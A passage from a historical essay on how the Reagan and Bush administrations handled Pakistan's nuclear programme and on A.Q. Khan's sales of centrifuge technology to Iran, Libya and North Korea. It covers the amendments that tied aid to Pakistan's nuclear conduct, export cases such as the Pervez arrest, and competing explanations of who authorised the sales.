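Officials in Washington disagreed about whether to sell Pakistan the receiver. CIA officials expected Pakistan to let China examine it, and the agency's deputy director advised against the sale. Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to meet Zia's request. Some intelligence analysts supported him, arguing that if the United States refused, it would lose the influence that had got Walters in to see Zia. Pakistan got the receiver. By the analysts' reasoning, American arms gave the United States influence only as long as they kept arriving, so officials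 could never use that influence by withholding them.

On 26 November Shultz wrote to Reagan that there was "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances". The options he offered ranged from cutting off aid to issuing another warning. When Zia visited Washington in December, Reagan gave him a list of things Pakistan must not do: assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or separate plutonium without inspection. Officials came to call these the red lines. The list left out enrichment, the activity for which Carter had cut off aid.

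Reagan added enrichment two years later, after a policy review. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (William Burr, 2015) reconstructs that review from State Department papers. Officials wrote in August 1984 that they faced a "stark choice", and they expected a serious defeat either way. If they accepted Pakistan's activities, Congress would almost certainly act against the aid and India might bomb the nuclear plants. If they ended the relationship, they would endanger the Afghan resistance and leave Pakistan with nothing to lose by building or testing a bomb.

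Zia had told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent, a level suited to power reactors, and American officials settled on a letter from Reagan to get this in writing. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted the letter to state that aid would end if Pakistan went higher, while the Pentagon preferred to speak of the "gravest impact". Reagan's letter of 12 September said that enrichment above 5 percent "would have the same significance" as crossing the other lines, but did not mention ending aid. Zia's reply ignored the 5 percent limit. In March 1985 the administration notified Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

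Pakistan soon passed the limit. Adelman told the White House in June 1986 that Pakistan was enriching uranium to levels high enough for at least one bomb and that Zia "has lied to us again". He proposed making Zia choose between enrichment and aid, but found no support. In August 1987 Michael Armacost, the State Department's third-ranking official, told Zia that, according to American information, Pakistan was enriching uranium above 90 percent at Kahuta. Zia laughed it off, then said the United States would have to accept his word.

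### The argument for carrying on

In September 1985, CIA analysts set out the case against cutting off aid to Pakistan. In Burr's summary, they saw Zia and the Pakistani public as deeply committed to a nuclear capability for protection against India. They argued that if the United States stopped aid, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and speed up work on the bomb. He might also fall from power, because he had gambled on close ties with Washington despite strong opposition at home.

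The prediction about Afghanistan is plausible but uncertain. Zia had his own reasons to resist a Soviet army on his border, so he might have kept helping the resistance without American money. The same analysts noted that he wanted to prevent the Soviets from consolidating their position. But British and Australian diplomats in Pakistan suggested in 1986 that he would seek an accommodation over Afghanistan if the aid ended.

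The prediction that a cut-off would speed up the bomb program had some support from experience, since the suspension of aid in 1979 had not stopped work at Kahuta. But it became less convincing later in the decade, because once Pakistan was making weapons-grade uranium while receiving American aid, there was less left for a cut-off to accelerate. Adelman was more hopeful about pressure. He accepted that Zia might resist, but thought he might also give way because the aid and arms were too valuable to lose. Nobody tested this while the Soviet army was in Afghanistan.

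The United States had considerable leverage over Pakistan. Military and economic aid came to about $600 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*, and Pakistan also depended on the United States for modern aircraft and missiles. American officials had good evidence of the enrichment and could have penalized Pakistan for it, but they chose to tolerate it.

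American officials did try to obstruct Pakistan's nuclear purchases. Their cables from 1981 and 1982 describe efforts to block nuclear-related exports from many countries, and Pakistani agents were looking for suppliers in Belgium, Finland, Japan, Sweden and Turkey. The officials believed that export controls could delay the programme but not stop it. For the administration, the great advantage of these controls was that they put the burden on suppliers without affecting American aid to Pakistan.

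### Three laws

Members of Congress were less willing to overlook the programme, and by 1985 three amendments tied aid to Pakistan's nuclear conduct.

| Amendment | What ended aid | Way round it | Use against Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington (1976) | Acquiring enrichment technology outside full international inspection | A waiver, which Congress granted for limited periods | Carter cut off aid in April 1979; waivers began in 1981 |
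| Solarz (1985) | Illegally obtaining, or trying to obtain, American goods that would contribute significantly to making a bomb | A presidential waiver on security grounds | Reagan invoked and waived it in January 1988 |
| Pressler (1985) | The absence of a yearly presidential certificate that Pakistan had no nuclear device and that aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one | No presidential waiver until 1998 | Bush could not certify in October 1990 |

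Under the 1985 Solarz amendment, aid continued until the president made a finding against the recipient, whereas under the Pressler amendment of the same year, it stopped unless he signed a certificate in Pakistan's favour. The Pressler amendment looks much stricter, but Reagan's officials had supported it to avoid something worse.

In the spring of 1984 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee adopted a text by Senators Alan Cranston and John Glenn that required the president to certify that Pakistan neither possessed a nuclear device nor was developing or acquiring one. Reagan could hardly have certified that after Walters's trips. Within weeks the committee voted nine to eight to replace it with a version that Larry Pressler and two other Republicans sponsored. The historian Rabia Akhtar's article in Dawn, *The correct narrative on Pressler*, calls the result a "blessing in disguise" for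 Pakistan, because it required the president to certify only that Pakistan did not possess a device. In a 1991 Christian Science Monitor article, *Keep the Pressure on Pakistan's Bomb Program*, Pressler described it as a compromise that Reagan had endorsed.

### What it meant to "possess" a bomb

Earlier laws had referred to manufacturing or acquiring a nuclear device. The term "possess" was new, so legal advisers at the State Department had to work out what it covered. According to Akhtar's summary of their report, which was not the department's official position, a country possessed a device if it had assembled one, or if it had made every necessary part and stored the parts in different places. A country that lacked at least one essential part did not possess a device, whether it had been unable to make the part or had decided not to.

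Suppose Pakistan had a proven design, working detonators and plenty of weapons-grade uranium, but had not yet shaped the uranium into a core. By this test it would have no device, and the president could sign. Once Pakistan machined the core, it would possess a device and aid would have to stop, even if it stored the core a hundred miles from the other parts. Under the Cranston-Glenn text, the president could not have signed in either case, because Pakistan was plainly developing a weapon.

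The advisers warned of "grey areas" that depended on when a country decided to stop short of completing a bomb. A government that could finish its bomb in a few days was in the same legal position as one that needed five years.

The certificate's other requirement, that aid would reduce the risk of Pakistan possessing a device, did little to close this gap. If Pakistan lacked only one part of a device, officials could argue that American aid was the reason it had not made that part, and this argument seemed stronger as Pakistan came closer to a weapon.

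Even on the lawyers' reading, the certificates were valid only if a part was missing, and there is little evidence that one was. According to Khan, Pakistan had stored Chinese uranium for two bombs since 1982 and had made a few bombs from its own uranium by 1985. If he was right, every certificate from 1986 onwards was false. In December 1985 the Defense Intelligence Agency had a report, which it was still trying to confirm, that Pakistan had "produced an atomic weapon" two months earlier. The State Department estimated in a July 1986 briefing book that Kahuta at full capacity could supply enough uranium for several bombs a year, but still concluded that Pakistan did not possess a bomb.

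Reagan certified on 27 October 1986. Soon afterwards, the press report *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* described intelligence, which officials considered reliable, that Pakistan had recently made dramatic progress. Officials may have sincerely believed that Pakistan had not taken the last step, since intelligence on a secret programme always has gaps. Akhtar's account makes that harder to accept. She writes that before the law passed, American officials assured Pakistan that the certificates would come for as long as the aid package lasted, and that Pakistan consented to the law. She does not identify the officials. If they did give this assurance, the administration promised its findings before it had the evidence.

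### The Pervez case

Meanwhile, American customs agents were catching Pakistani buyers. In July 1984 they arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid at Houston airport for trying to smuggle out krytrons, high-speed switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. After a plea bargain, his only real punishment was deportation. State Department lawyers had drafted a request for vigorous prosecution, but Arch Turrentine, a senior official at the arms control agency, thought some of their colleagues may have held back for fear of upsetting relations with Pakistan. Anger over the case led Representative Stephen Solarz to write his amendment.

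Its first test came in July 1987, when agents arrested another Pakistani, Arshad Pervez. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes the case. Pervez wanted a special grade of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuges, and beryllium, which can be used in a bomb's neutron source. He had tried to bribe a customs official for an export licence, and his notebooks contained the words "atom" and "military". He was buying for Inam ul-Haq, a retired Pakistani brigadier whose company American officials had already identified as an agent of Khan's procurement network. Inam slipped out of the United States just before he could be arrested.

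The arrest started a six-month dispute between the arms control agency and the State Department. Adelman wanted Reagan to invoke the Solarz amendment, cut off aid, and restore it only if Pakistan ended its illegal purchases and accepted a verifiable halt to enrichment above 5 percent. He feared that State Department lawyers would "lawyer their way around" the law. The department argued that it had to see all the evidence first. In talking points for Congress, it also warned against a "hasty reaction" while talks with the Soviet Union over Afghanistan were at a critical stage. It said Soviet leaders might be less willing to settle if they doubted that the United States and Pakistan could work together.

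The waiver of the Symington amendment ran out on 30 September 1987, which halted new aid commitments, and Congress was in no hurry to renew it. Adelman urged Reagan to delay the Pressler certificate and use the lapse to press Zia, but Shultz recommended certifying immediately. On 17 December a jury convicted Pervez on five of eight counts, and the same day Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device.

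The department's intelligence bureau challenged the idea that Pervez might have been acting alone. Its director, Morton Abramowitz, wrote on 29 December that the buyers depended on the Pakistani government, which approved of their work, protected them and paid for it. The White House accepted the facts and invoked the Solarz amendment on 15 January 1988, but waived it in the same announcement, citing American strategic interests and a Pakistani promise to tighten procurement procedures.

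Representative James Leach had foreseen this at a hearing the previous summer. He said that the amendment put the administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was virtually inevitable, and he suggested a partial cut-off instead. The administration would do almost anything to avoid a penalty that would disrupt its whole Afghan policy, and the law offered no smaller one. Norman Wulf of the arms control agency had suggested withholding particular military deliveries, such as radar aircraft, until Pakistan reduced its enrichment, but a reader wrote "NO" beside the paragraph containing his proposal.

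Pervez later won the right to a new trial, pleaded no contest to the beryllium charge and left prison in April 1990.

### Richard Barlow's account

Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst, worked on the investigation that led to the arrest. He maintains that State Department officials warned some of its targets and that others in the government misled Congress to protect the aid.

There is some evidence that the warnings took place. Armacost told Zia in August 1987 that the State Department had alerted Pakistan, through letters and talks, to an issue that needed urgent attention. Zia replied, "I understand the idea of warning." The exchange could mean that officials had tipped off Inam, or only that they had told Pakistan to stop its smuggling.

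The evidence about what Congress was told is better, and it matters because Congress was the body most likely to stop the aid. In July 1987 Barlow accompanied General David Einsel, the senior intelligence officer for nuclear proliferation, to a secret briefing for a House subcommittee, where he openly contradicted Einsel. In an interview reported by Dawn, Barlow said he had told members that there had been "scores" of illegal transactions and that the buyers were agents of the Pakistani government. He later sought compensation for the loss of his career, and the Senate referred his claim to the Court of Federal Claims. In *Barlow v. United States*, the court's hearing officer, Bruggink, accepted that Einsel's testimony had been materially incorrect, although written submissions later corrected it. One of Barlow's CIA superiors testified that he did not think the error was accidental.

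Barlow's account of 1989 is more doubtful. He had moved to the Pentagon, where he complained that officials were concealing intelligence from Congress, partly to win approval for a $1.4 billion sale of F-16s. In August he received notice that he would lose his job. Bruggink found that Barlow had suffered no injustice. Bruggink attributed much of the trouble to mutual dislike between Barlow and his supervisor, and concluded that the CIA witness at a disputed briefing in July had told the truth.

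But Bruggink never saw the transcript of that briefing, because the government had invoked the state secrets privilege. The U.S. House of Representatives' *For the relief of Richard M. Barlow of Bozeman, Montana* (2008), a bill to pay Barlow $1.9 million, asserts that the withheld evidence included sworn statements from senior officials supporting him. The bill presents its sponsor's case for Barlow and should carry less weight than a court's findings, but the court reached those findings without some of the most relevant evidence.

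### What the restraint achieved

Reagan's officials did not think they had given up on nonproliferation. In his December 1987 certification, Reagan told Congress that aid was "the most effective means" of dissuading Pakistan from acquiring a bomb. The following month the White House claimed that Pakistan was still honouring crucial nonproliferation criteria. The best evidence for their view is that Pakistan did not test a bomb until May 1998. The delay also fits Rabinowitz and Miller's argument that American governments bargained for limits once they had failed to prevent a bomb.

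Keeping Pakistan from testing a bomb in the 1980s may have helped to avoid a war with India. India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, had said in 1979 that if Pakistan tested a bomb or was ready to, he would act at once "to smash it", and American analysts later worried that India would bomb Kahuta.

Still, Pakistan gave up little by not testing. It had a design that China had already exploded, and notes on a State Department paper from June 1985 indicate that American weapons experts thought Pakistan could have "high confidence" in its weapon without a nuclear test. Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, had told American officials in 1979 that the value of a nuclear capability lay in possessing it. The aid also cannot fully explain why Pakistan waited until 1998, because most of it stopped in 1990. Pakistan tested only after India did that year. It had faced the prospect of further American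 sanctions for a test throughout, and fear of them may have helped to deter it.

The other limits were less effective. Pakistan broke the enrichment limit within two years of Reagan's letter. Khan's associates made their centrifuge deal with Iran in 1987, although Reagan had told Zia not to transfer such technology. The policy may have delayed testing, but it did not stop Pakistan from making weapons material or prevent the technology from leaving the country.

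### Why the aid stopped in 1990

In October 1990 President Bush could not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, so the Pressler amendment ended most economic and military aid. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, and many Pakistanis concluded that the Americans no longer needed them. Wulf had predicted in December 1987 that the relationship would not survive the war unless Pakistan accepted real nuclear limits.

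The dates do not quite fit this explanation. Bush signed a certificate on 5 October 1989, nearly eight months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. If the withdrawal had been enough to end American tolerance, he could have refused to sign. His *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1989) repeats the law's wording and gives no reasons. Pakistan was still useful that year because it was backing the rebels against the Soviet-supported government in Kabul.

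Alternatively, American intelligence may have learned something new. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said on television in 1991 that Pakistan had machined six nuclear warheads in July 1990. If the administration had the same information, it knew that Pakistan had made the missing part and so possessed a nuclear device even under the State Department lawyers' reading of "possess".

New evidence is not a sufficient explanation either. Officials had received alarming reports since 1985 and had still found ways to certify. Some later said they had certified in 1989 knowing that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines. *Pakistan's Nuclear Program* argues that Pakistan became a covert nuclear power long before 1990, perhaps as early as 1979. A 1979 date is hard to reconcile with American estimates that Kahuta could not produce enough uranium for a test before 1983, but a date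 in the mid-1980s would fit Khan's account. If Pakistan had a weapon by then, the only change in 1990 was that the United States became willing to acknowledge it.

The most likely answer combines the two. The evidence from 1990 probably explains why Bush could not sign that year, although he had signed the year before. The Soviet withdrawal explains why his administration did not fight harder for a way round the law, as Reagan's had in 1981 and 1987. Congress was also losing patience. It had renewed the Symington waiver for only two and a half years instead of the six Reagan wanted, and on 27 September 1990 Solarz wrote to Bush urging him to end the aid.

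The cut-off stopped delivery of 28 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered, and almost five years later Pressler (1995) told the Senate that they were still undelivered. By then the sanction could only punish Pakistan for having the bomb. In 1995 Congress exempted most economic aid from the ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000), although Pakistan had not given up its weapons.

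## Selling onward: the Khan network in Iran, North Korea and Libya

In 1987, despite Reagan's red line against such transfers, Khan's associates began selling centrifuge technology to Iran. This was onward proliferation, in which a state, or people within it, passes on sensitive technology that the state obtained from others. Some writers call it secondary proliferation, as in RUSI's *The Khan network*. Khan later sold both the centrifuge designs he had taken from the Netherlands and the Chinese bomb design.

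Pakistan's government has always maintained that Khan sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya without its permission. Whether that is true matters to Pakistan's patrons, because a patron can press a government only over what that government controls.

### From buying to selling

The sales business grew out of the purchasing network Khan built in the 1970s to get round Western export controls. Christopher Clary traced this history in a 2005 thesis, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) summarised. Clary called the result "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever". The fullest published account is a 2007 dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. Its chapter on the sales is *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (reposted by Muhammad Tahir, 2009).

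In the mid-1980s Khan's laboratory began moving from the P-1 centrifuge to the faster P-2, which left it with surplus P-1 machines and parts. Khan also reportedly started ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. According to Laufer, Western intelligence services missed the change because they thought he was working only for Pakistan's programme.

Only Pakistan's president had the authority to question what Khan imported or exported, according to the IISS dossier. The war in Afghanistan also helped him avoid scrutiny, because American arms for the resistance were passing through Pakistan in secret and officials had stopped asking about military cargo.

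The network's base in Dubai was SMB, a family business that had sold computers to Khan. S. Mohamed Farouq, an Indian-born businessman, headed it until his Sri Lankan nephew, Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, took over and became Khan's chief organiser abroad. Several of Khan's old European suppliers joined in because they earned much more from the network's exports than from supplying Pakistan. Dubai suited them all because so many goods passed through it on their way elsewhere. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, told an IAEA meeting that one Iranian official had boasted that "you can get anything you need from Dubai".

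Khan also advertised. From 1987 his scientists published papers on building centrifuges that included details Western governments kept secret. In November 2000 his laboratory had a stand at an arms fair in Karachi, where a reporter from Jane's, the defence publisher, picked up a catalogue of nuclear products. According to Breivik and Toft, staff assured the reporter that everything on offer had government approval for export.

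For some years Khan mostly sold equipment his laboratory no longer wanted. Libya's order for 10,000 new P-2 centrifuges was too big to fill that way. Each machine has about 100 parts, so the network needed around a million parts. David Albright, a former IAEA inspector, told Pollack for *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan* (2012) that people would have noticed if Khan had made them all at his laboratory.

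The network divided the work among workshops in several countries. In Malaysia, a 40-person factory called SCOPE machined aluminium parts for Tahir. Its staff believed they were supplying the oil and gas industry in Dubai. SCOPE sent the parts to Dubai, where the network repackaged them and shipped them to Libya. Companies in Turkey assembled motors and the frequency converters that control their speed. A South African firm built the pipework for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges, and this pipework filled 11 shipping containers. Most Western countries controlled exports of whole centrifuges and their major parts, but not exports of basic components.

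The IISS dossier values the SCOPE contract at $3.5 million, while Laufer gives $13 million. Somebody probably confused the currencies, because 13 million Malaysian ringgit were worth about $3.4 million at the time.

About 50 people were active in the network. Fitzpatrick, who edited the dossier, described it as a loose set of connected suppliers and intermediaries, some of whom started deals without Khan. According to the Carnegie Endowment, most of the companies did not know what they were contributing to. Some suppliers did, including Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa, who told the BBC that he had known his equipment was for Libya.

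### The deals

Most of the entries below come from the dossier. The dates of the Libyan deals follow the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008).

| Customer | Date of deal | Goods | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 | P-1 drawings, sample parts and a list of suppliers | $3 million |
| Iraq (offer only) | 1990 | Bomb design and enrichment technology | $5 million in advance, plus 10 percent commission on purchases |
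| Libya | 1989–91 | Information on the P-1 | Not published |
| Iran | 1993–94 | Parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges, drawings of the P-2 | $3 million as a first payment; total unknown |
| Libya | 1997 | 20 P-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more | Included in the total below |
| North Korea | Late 1990s | About 20 centrifuges, drawings, uranium hexafluoride and training | Disputed |
| Libya | 2000 | Parts for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride and, later, a bomb design | At least $100 million for all the Libyan sales |

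### Iran

Iran first asked the Pakistani government for help. Zia's aides later said he had told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians without giving them anything substantial. In 1987 Iranian officials met Farouq and Tahir in Dubai instead, and received a handwritten page of goods for sale, ranging from one dismantled centrifuge to the materials for 2,000. They bought a few items and used the list of suppliers to shop for others themselves.

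Physical evidence confirms that Iran later had Pakistani centrifuges. In 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it had made its centrifuges itself. Inspectors then found traces of highly enriched uranium on them, left from when Khan's laboratory had used the same parts. Iran had to admit either that it had secretly enriched the uranium or that it had a foreign supplier. In October it admitted that the equipment had come from Pakistan.

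There is also documentary evidence of the 1987 deal. In 2005 Iran showed the IAEA the handwritten page and a plan for six cascades, or linked groups, of 168 centrifuges each. Iran's pilot plant at Natanz has room for a similar number, six cascades of 164. But as of April 2007, Iran had not let the agency take the originals of the offer away for forensic examination.

The sellers also provided 15 pages on casting uranium metal into hemispheres, a step in making a bomb. Iran says it did not ask for them. That is doubtful because, according to Breivik and Toft, the original offer included equipment for the same process.

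The evidence for the dates and payments is mostly testimony, and the witnesses disagree. Iran says it had no contact with the network between 1987 and mid-1993. Pakistan's government says the shipments took place from 1989 to 1991 and then stopped. Tahir supported Iran's account of the later deal when he told the Malaysian police that he had sent two containers of used centrifuges in 1994 and handled a payment of $3 million. He also told the IAEA that Iran received three complete P-2 machines in 1997, but he had no documents to prove it, and Iran denies it.

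Iranian engineers complained about the quality of the network's goods, and some of the old machines reportedly broke when they unpacked them. Still, the drawings and samples let Iran skip many research steps and begin making its own centrifuges.

### Libya

Far more is known about Libya because its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his weapons programme in December 2003, two months after Western officials stopped a shipment of centrifuge parts. Libya then let inspectors see its equipment and gave them details of its payments.

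Even so, Libya's first account was incomplete, and dated its plan to enrich uranium with Khan's help to 1995. Members of the network gave the IAEA a different account, and Libya supplied a new timeline in 2007 and 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. In the new timeline, Khan offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but the Libyans declined because they thought it was beyond their abilities. They bought information from him a few years later and felt they had overpaid.

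The IAEA calls such a statement "consistent" if it agrees with all the evidence, and "not inconsistent" if nothing contradicts it but inspectors lack the information to confirm it. Libya's account of the P-2 order is "consistent", because inspectors had examined the equipment and shipping papers and interviewed members of the network. Libya's account of the whole programme is only "not inconsistent". The evidence for the 1984 meeting is therefore weaker than the evidence for the later deliveries.

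Inspectors also linked the Libyan goods to Khan's other customers. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), the drawings in Libya shared features with P-1 parts that inspectors had seen in Iran. Two sample P-2 machines that reached Libya in 2000 carried traces of highly enriched uranium from Pakistan's programme.

Libya was still years from a bomb. It never received the rotors, the fast-spinning parts that a centrifuge needs to work. The network had trouble making them abroad and eventually planned to produce them in Libya, in a workshop code-named Project Machine Shop 1001. Khan suggested disguising the centrifuge buildings as goat or camel farms.

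In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya papers for the Chinese bomb design, mostly in English with some Chinese text. Libya later handed them over in a bag from an Islamabad dry cleaner. The papers covered about 95 percent of the design and explained how to cast the uranium core, but lacked the electronics and some important drawings of the explosive lenses that compress the core. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that the weapon was too big for Libya's missiles but would apparently have fitted North Korea's No-dong and Iran's Shahab-3. Libya said it had never worked on the design, and the IAEA found no sign that it had.

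The papers are strong evidence of what the network could supply, but they do not prove that Iran or North Korea received the same design. Both countries deny receiving it, but the network had little reason to offer it only to Libya, its least capable customer.

The uranium hexafluoride may have come from North Korea, another of Khan's customers. American experts found plutonium traces on one container that matched traces from North Korea's main nuclear site, and suspicious bank transfers also suggested a North Korean source. IAEA tests did not find the same traces, though inspectors had taken fewer samples. Even if the match was correct, the container could have passed through North Korea without the gas coming from there. If North Korea did supply the gas, it bought enrichment technology from the network and sold uranium to it within a few years.

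Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA investigation, told Pollack that records listed shipments nobody had found and that members of the network spoke of a "fourth customer". Pollack suspects this customer was India, whose centrifuges closely resemble the P-2. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer who worked on the Libyan order, had also supplied India's programme, according to a South African court document. The evidence is circumstantial and implicates one of Khan's suppliers more than Khan himself.

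### North Korea

The evidence for the sale to North Korea is much thinner, because inspectors had no access to the country, which denied making the purchase. Pakistan's purchases of missiles from North Korea are better established. In 1992 Pakistani officials went to North Korea to see a prototype of the No-dong, a missile with a range of 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres, and in 1995 Pakistan apparently ordered between 12 and 25 of them. Khan's laboratory tested its own version, the Ghauri, in 1998.

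Most of what is known about the centrifuges comes from Khan's interrogation and from President Musharraf. In a signed confession that Pakistan has not published, Khan reportedly admitted supplying "old and discarded" machines, drawings and uranium hexafluoride. Musharraf put the number of centrifuges at "probably a dozen" in 2005 and at "nearly two dozen" in his memoirs the next year.

Two events support the claim that North Korea was building centrifuges. In April 2003 French, German and Egyptian authorities stopped a ship in the Suez Canal carrying 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes bound for North Korea. The tubes matched the casings of Urenco centrifuges. In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors what looked like a working centrifuge plant, with machines similar to the P-2. Neither shows who supplied the design or what North Korea gave in return.

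Many analysts believe that Pakistan traded centrifuges for North Korean missiles. Hwang Jang Yop, a senior North Korean official who defected, said the two countries agreed to such a deal in the summer of 1996. Pakistan was in a financial crisis that year, with enough foreign currency for only three weeks of imports. There is also little public evidence that North Korea paid Khan. Pakistan's government would have had good reason to publicise any payments it found, because they would have made him look like a lone criminal.

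Pakistan insists that it paid $210 million in cash. The price is plausible, at roughly $8 million to $18 million per missile, including the technology, compared with estimates of $1.5 million to $6 million for other North Korean missiles. Pakistan could probably have afforded the deal, since its arms imports were worth $819 million in 1995–96. But even if it paid cash, it could also have supplied centrifuges.

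Khan also alleged that North Korea had bribed a top general. He did so in a letter he wrote to his wife for safekeeping, after a newspaper reported on 10 December 2003 that managers from his laboratory had been arrested. According to Pollack, Khan claimed that the general had taken $3 million from North Korea through him and had then told him to send "some drawings and machines". Khan also admitted that he "must have got" $1 million for supplying Iran, so he was not writing purely to clear his name. But he expected to be arrested, and in the letter he blamed the generals who would be responsible for his arrest and gave instructions for passing his version to friendly journalists.

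Khan later admitted sending the centrifuges as part payment for the missiles, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a bribe fully explains the transfer. Both accounts could be true if a general took money for approving an exchange that also saved Pakistan money. Khan also had his own reason to please the North Koreans, because the centrifuges may have sped up the missile deliveries he needed in his rivalry with the atomic energy commission.

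Part payment is the most likely explanation, because it fits both Khan's admission and the defector's account. No published document shows that the Pakistani government agreed to it.

### Rogue scientist, state policy or unchecked official

Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004, taking sole responsibility for what he called "errors of judgment related to unauthorized proliferation activities", and Musharraf pardoned him. After Musharraf's power weakened, Khan said that the military agency in charge of nuclear security had written the statement and that he had merely insisted on adding that he acted "in good faith". At various other times he blamed only the military or only foreigners.

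Pakistan's government has told a more consistent story, in which Khan acted for profit and nobody above him knew. But foreign investigators cannot check that story because the government has refused to let them question him in person. *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*, by Yourish and D'Souza, quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, as saying the day after the confession that "Dr. Khan was not working alone". With witnesses this unreliable, comparing each explanation with the facts of each sale is more useful than relying on testimony.

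Libya best supports the view that Khan was a rogue scientist. Pakistan had no alliance with Libya in 1997 and little to gain from arming it. The largest deliveries came after Musharraf had removed Khan from his laboratory in March 2001, and most of the parts came from factories outside Pakistan. The network also passed on the bomb design very casually, given its value to Pakistan. Still, the centrifuges that Libya received in 1997 and 2000 came from Pakistan's own programme while Khan was running it.

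The explanation that Khan acted as a rogue is much less convincing for North Korea. Pakistani military aircraft probably carried some of the centrifuges, and the missile trade that gave Khan his opportunity was government business. Albright and Hinderstein think the Pakistani government is more likely to have known about or approved this sale than any other. Khan claimed that three successive army chiefs, including Musharraf, knew of it, but current and former officers deny this.

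Even in North Korea's case, the evidence for state policy is incomplete, because officials who knew about the missiles did not necessarily know about the centrifuges. In 2000 a foreign intelligence service warned Pakistan that a plane bound for North Korea was carrying "irregular cargo" for Khan. Pakistani intelligence officers searched the plane and found nothing, apparently because someone had tipped Khan off. The search suggests that the officers did not know of any government approval for the cargo, though the army's leaders may have approved it without telling them.

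Pakistan's leaders were divided over Iran. General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, wanted an alliance with Iran in defiance of the United States. He denies authorising any nuclear exports, but according to Breivik and Toft he has admitted that Khan told him about a transfer of used centrifuges. Beg says Khan assured him that they were too outdated to help much. Two former Pakistani officials said that Iran's president asked Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto in 1989 to approve a nuclear deal that Beg had started, and that she refused. Robert Oakley, the American ambassador, said that her successor also rejected an agreement with Iran in 1991.

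Beg may have encouraged Khan, but the timing of Khan's sales does not match Beg's influence. The first deal came in 1987, before Beg was army chief, and the second about two years after he left. No consistent policy explains why Khan's intermediary also offered a bomb design to Iraq, Iran's bitter enemy, in 1990. IAEA officials were convinced that the offer was genuine, but the Iraqis feared a trap, and the Gulf War soon ended the matter.

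Most of the evidence fits the explanation that Khan had so much freedom as an official that nobody checked him. The guards at his laboratory reported to him, and their job was to protect it from foreign spies rather than to watch him. No one monitored his travels for more than twenty years. From Zia's death in 1988 until Musharraf took power in 1999, the president, the prime minister and the army chief competed for control, so each could assume that another had approved what Khan was doing.

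This would have let Khan use the army's sympathy for Iran, add centrifuges to an official missile deal and sell to Libya as a private business. The IISS dossier similarly concludes that the state's involvement ranged along a spectrum from official purchases for Pakistan's own bomb to the Libyan sales.

This explanation can excuse almost everyone, but Pakistan's leaders had given Khan his freedom and kept renewing it, even when they had reason to be suspicious. Scientists at his laboratory reportedly warned the authorities about him in 1998. In early 1999 Musharraf, then army chief, learned that North Korean nuclear experts had received secret briefings at the laboratory. Khan denied it when Musharraf questioned him. Soon after Musharraf took power, investigators found that Khan had $8 million in bank accounts, but Musharraf chose not to confront him. He let Khan's contract expire in 2001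 and made him an adviser. By then Pakistan's government was tolerating its own official's conduct, at least in the sense that it had good reason to investigate him and decided not to.

### What a patron could have demanded

If the sales were state policy, a patron could threaten to withdraw its support and expect the government to end the sales. But a government that controls its nuclear exports can also use them as a threat. Henry Rowen, an American assistant secretary of defence, said Beg told him in 1990 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if the United States did not give it enough support. Beg calls this a lie. If Rowen is right, the United States risked causing onward proliferation by punishing Pakistan for making its own bomb.

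The dates do not establish whether that risk was real. Khan's second deal with Iran came three or four years after the United States cut off aid to Pakistan in October 1990, but he made his first while the United States was still supporting Pakistan, so American aid had not been enough to prevent the sales.

If Khan was a rogue scientist, cutting off aid would have punished leaders who knew nothing about his business. A patron would have done better to show them its evidence and ask them to arrest him. Their response would also have tested the rogue-scientist explanation, because leaders who had seen good evidence and still protected Khan could no longer claim ignorance.

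If Khan was an unchecked official, even a sincere promise from the president was worth little, because nobody could enforce it. A patron would have had to demand practical controls, such as audits of the laboratory's purchases, customs inspections of its cargo and guards who did not report to Khan. Pakistan had a strong reason to refuse, since the secrecy that hid Khan's exports also protected its own illegal imports. Tolerating Pakistan's programme therefore carried a danger that American officials could not remove with a red line against transfers. As long as Pakistan smuggled parts for its own bomb, it needed skilled smugglers, who could also work for other customers.

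By the time of the Libyan order, even full cooperation from Pakistan would not have stopped the network. Its government could arrest Khan, but it had no power over a factory in Malaysia or a trading company in Dubai. Stopping the network required help from the many countries where its suppliers worked, most of which were not really clients of the United States or China. The IAEA also found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to pass on.

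## Acting late: how the Khan network was watched and closed

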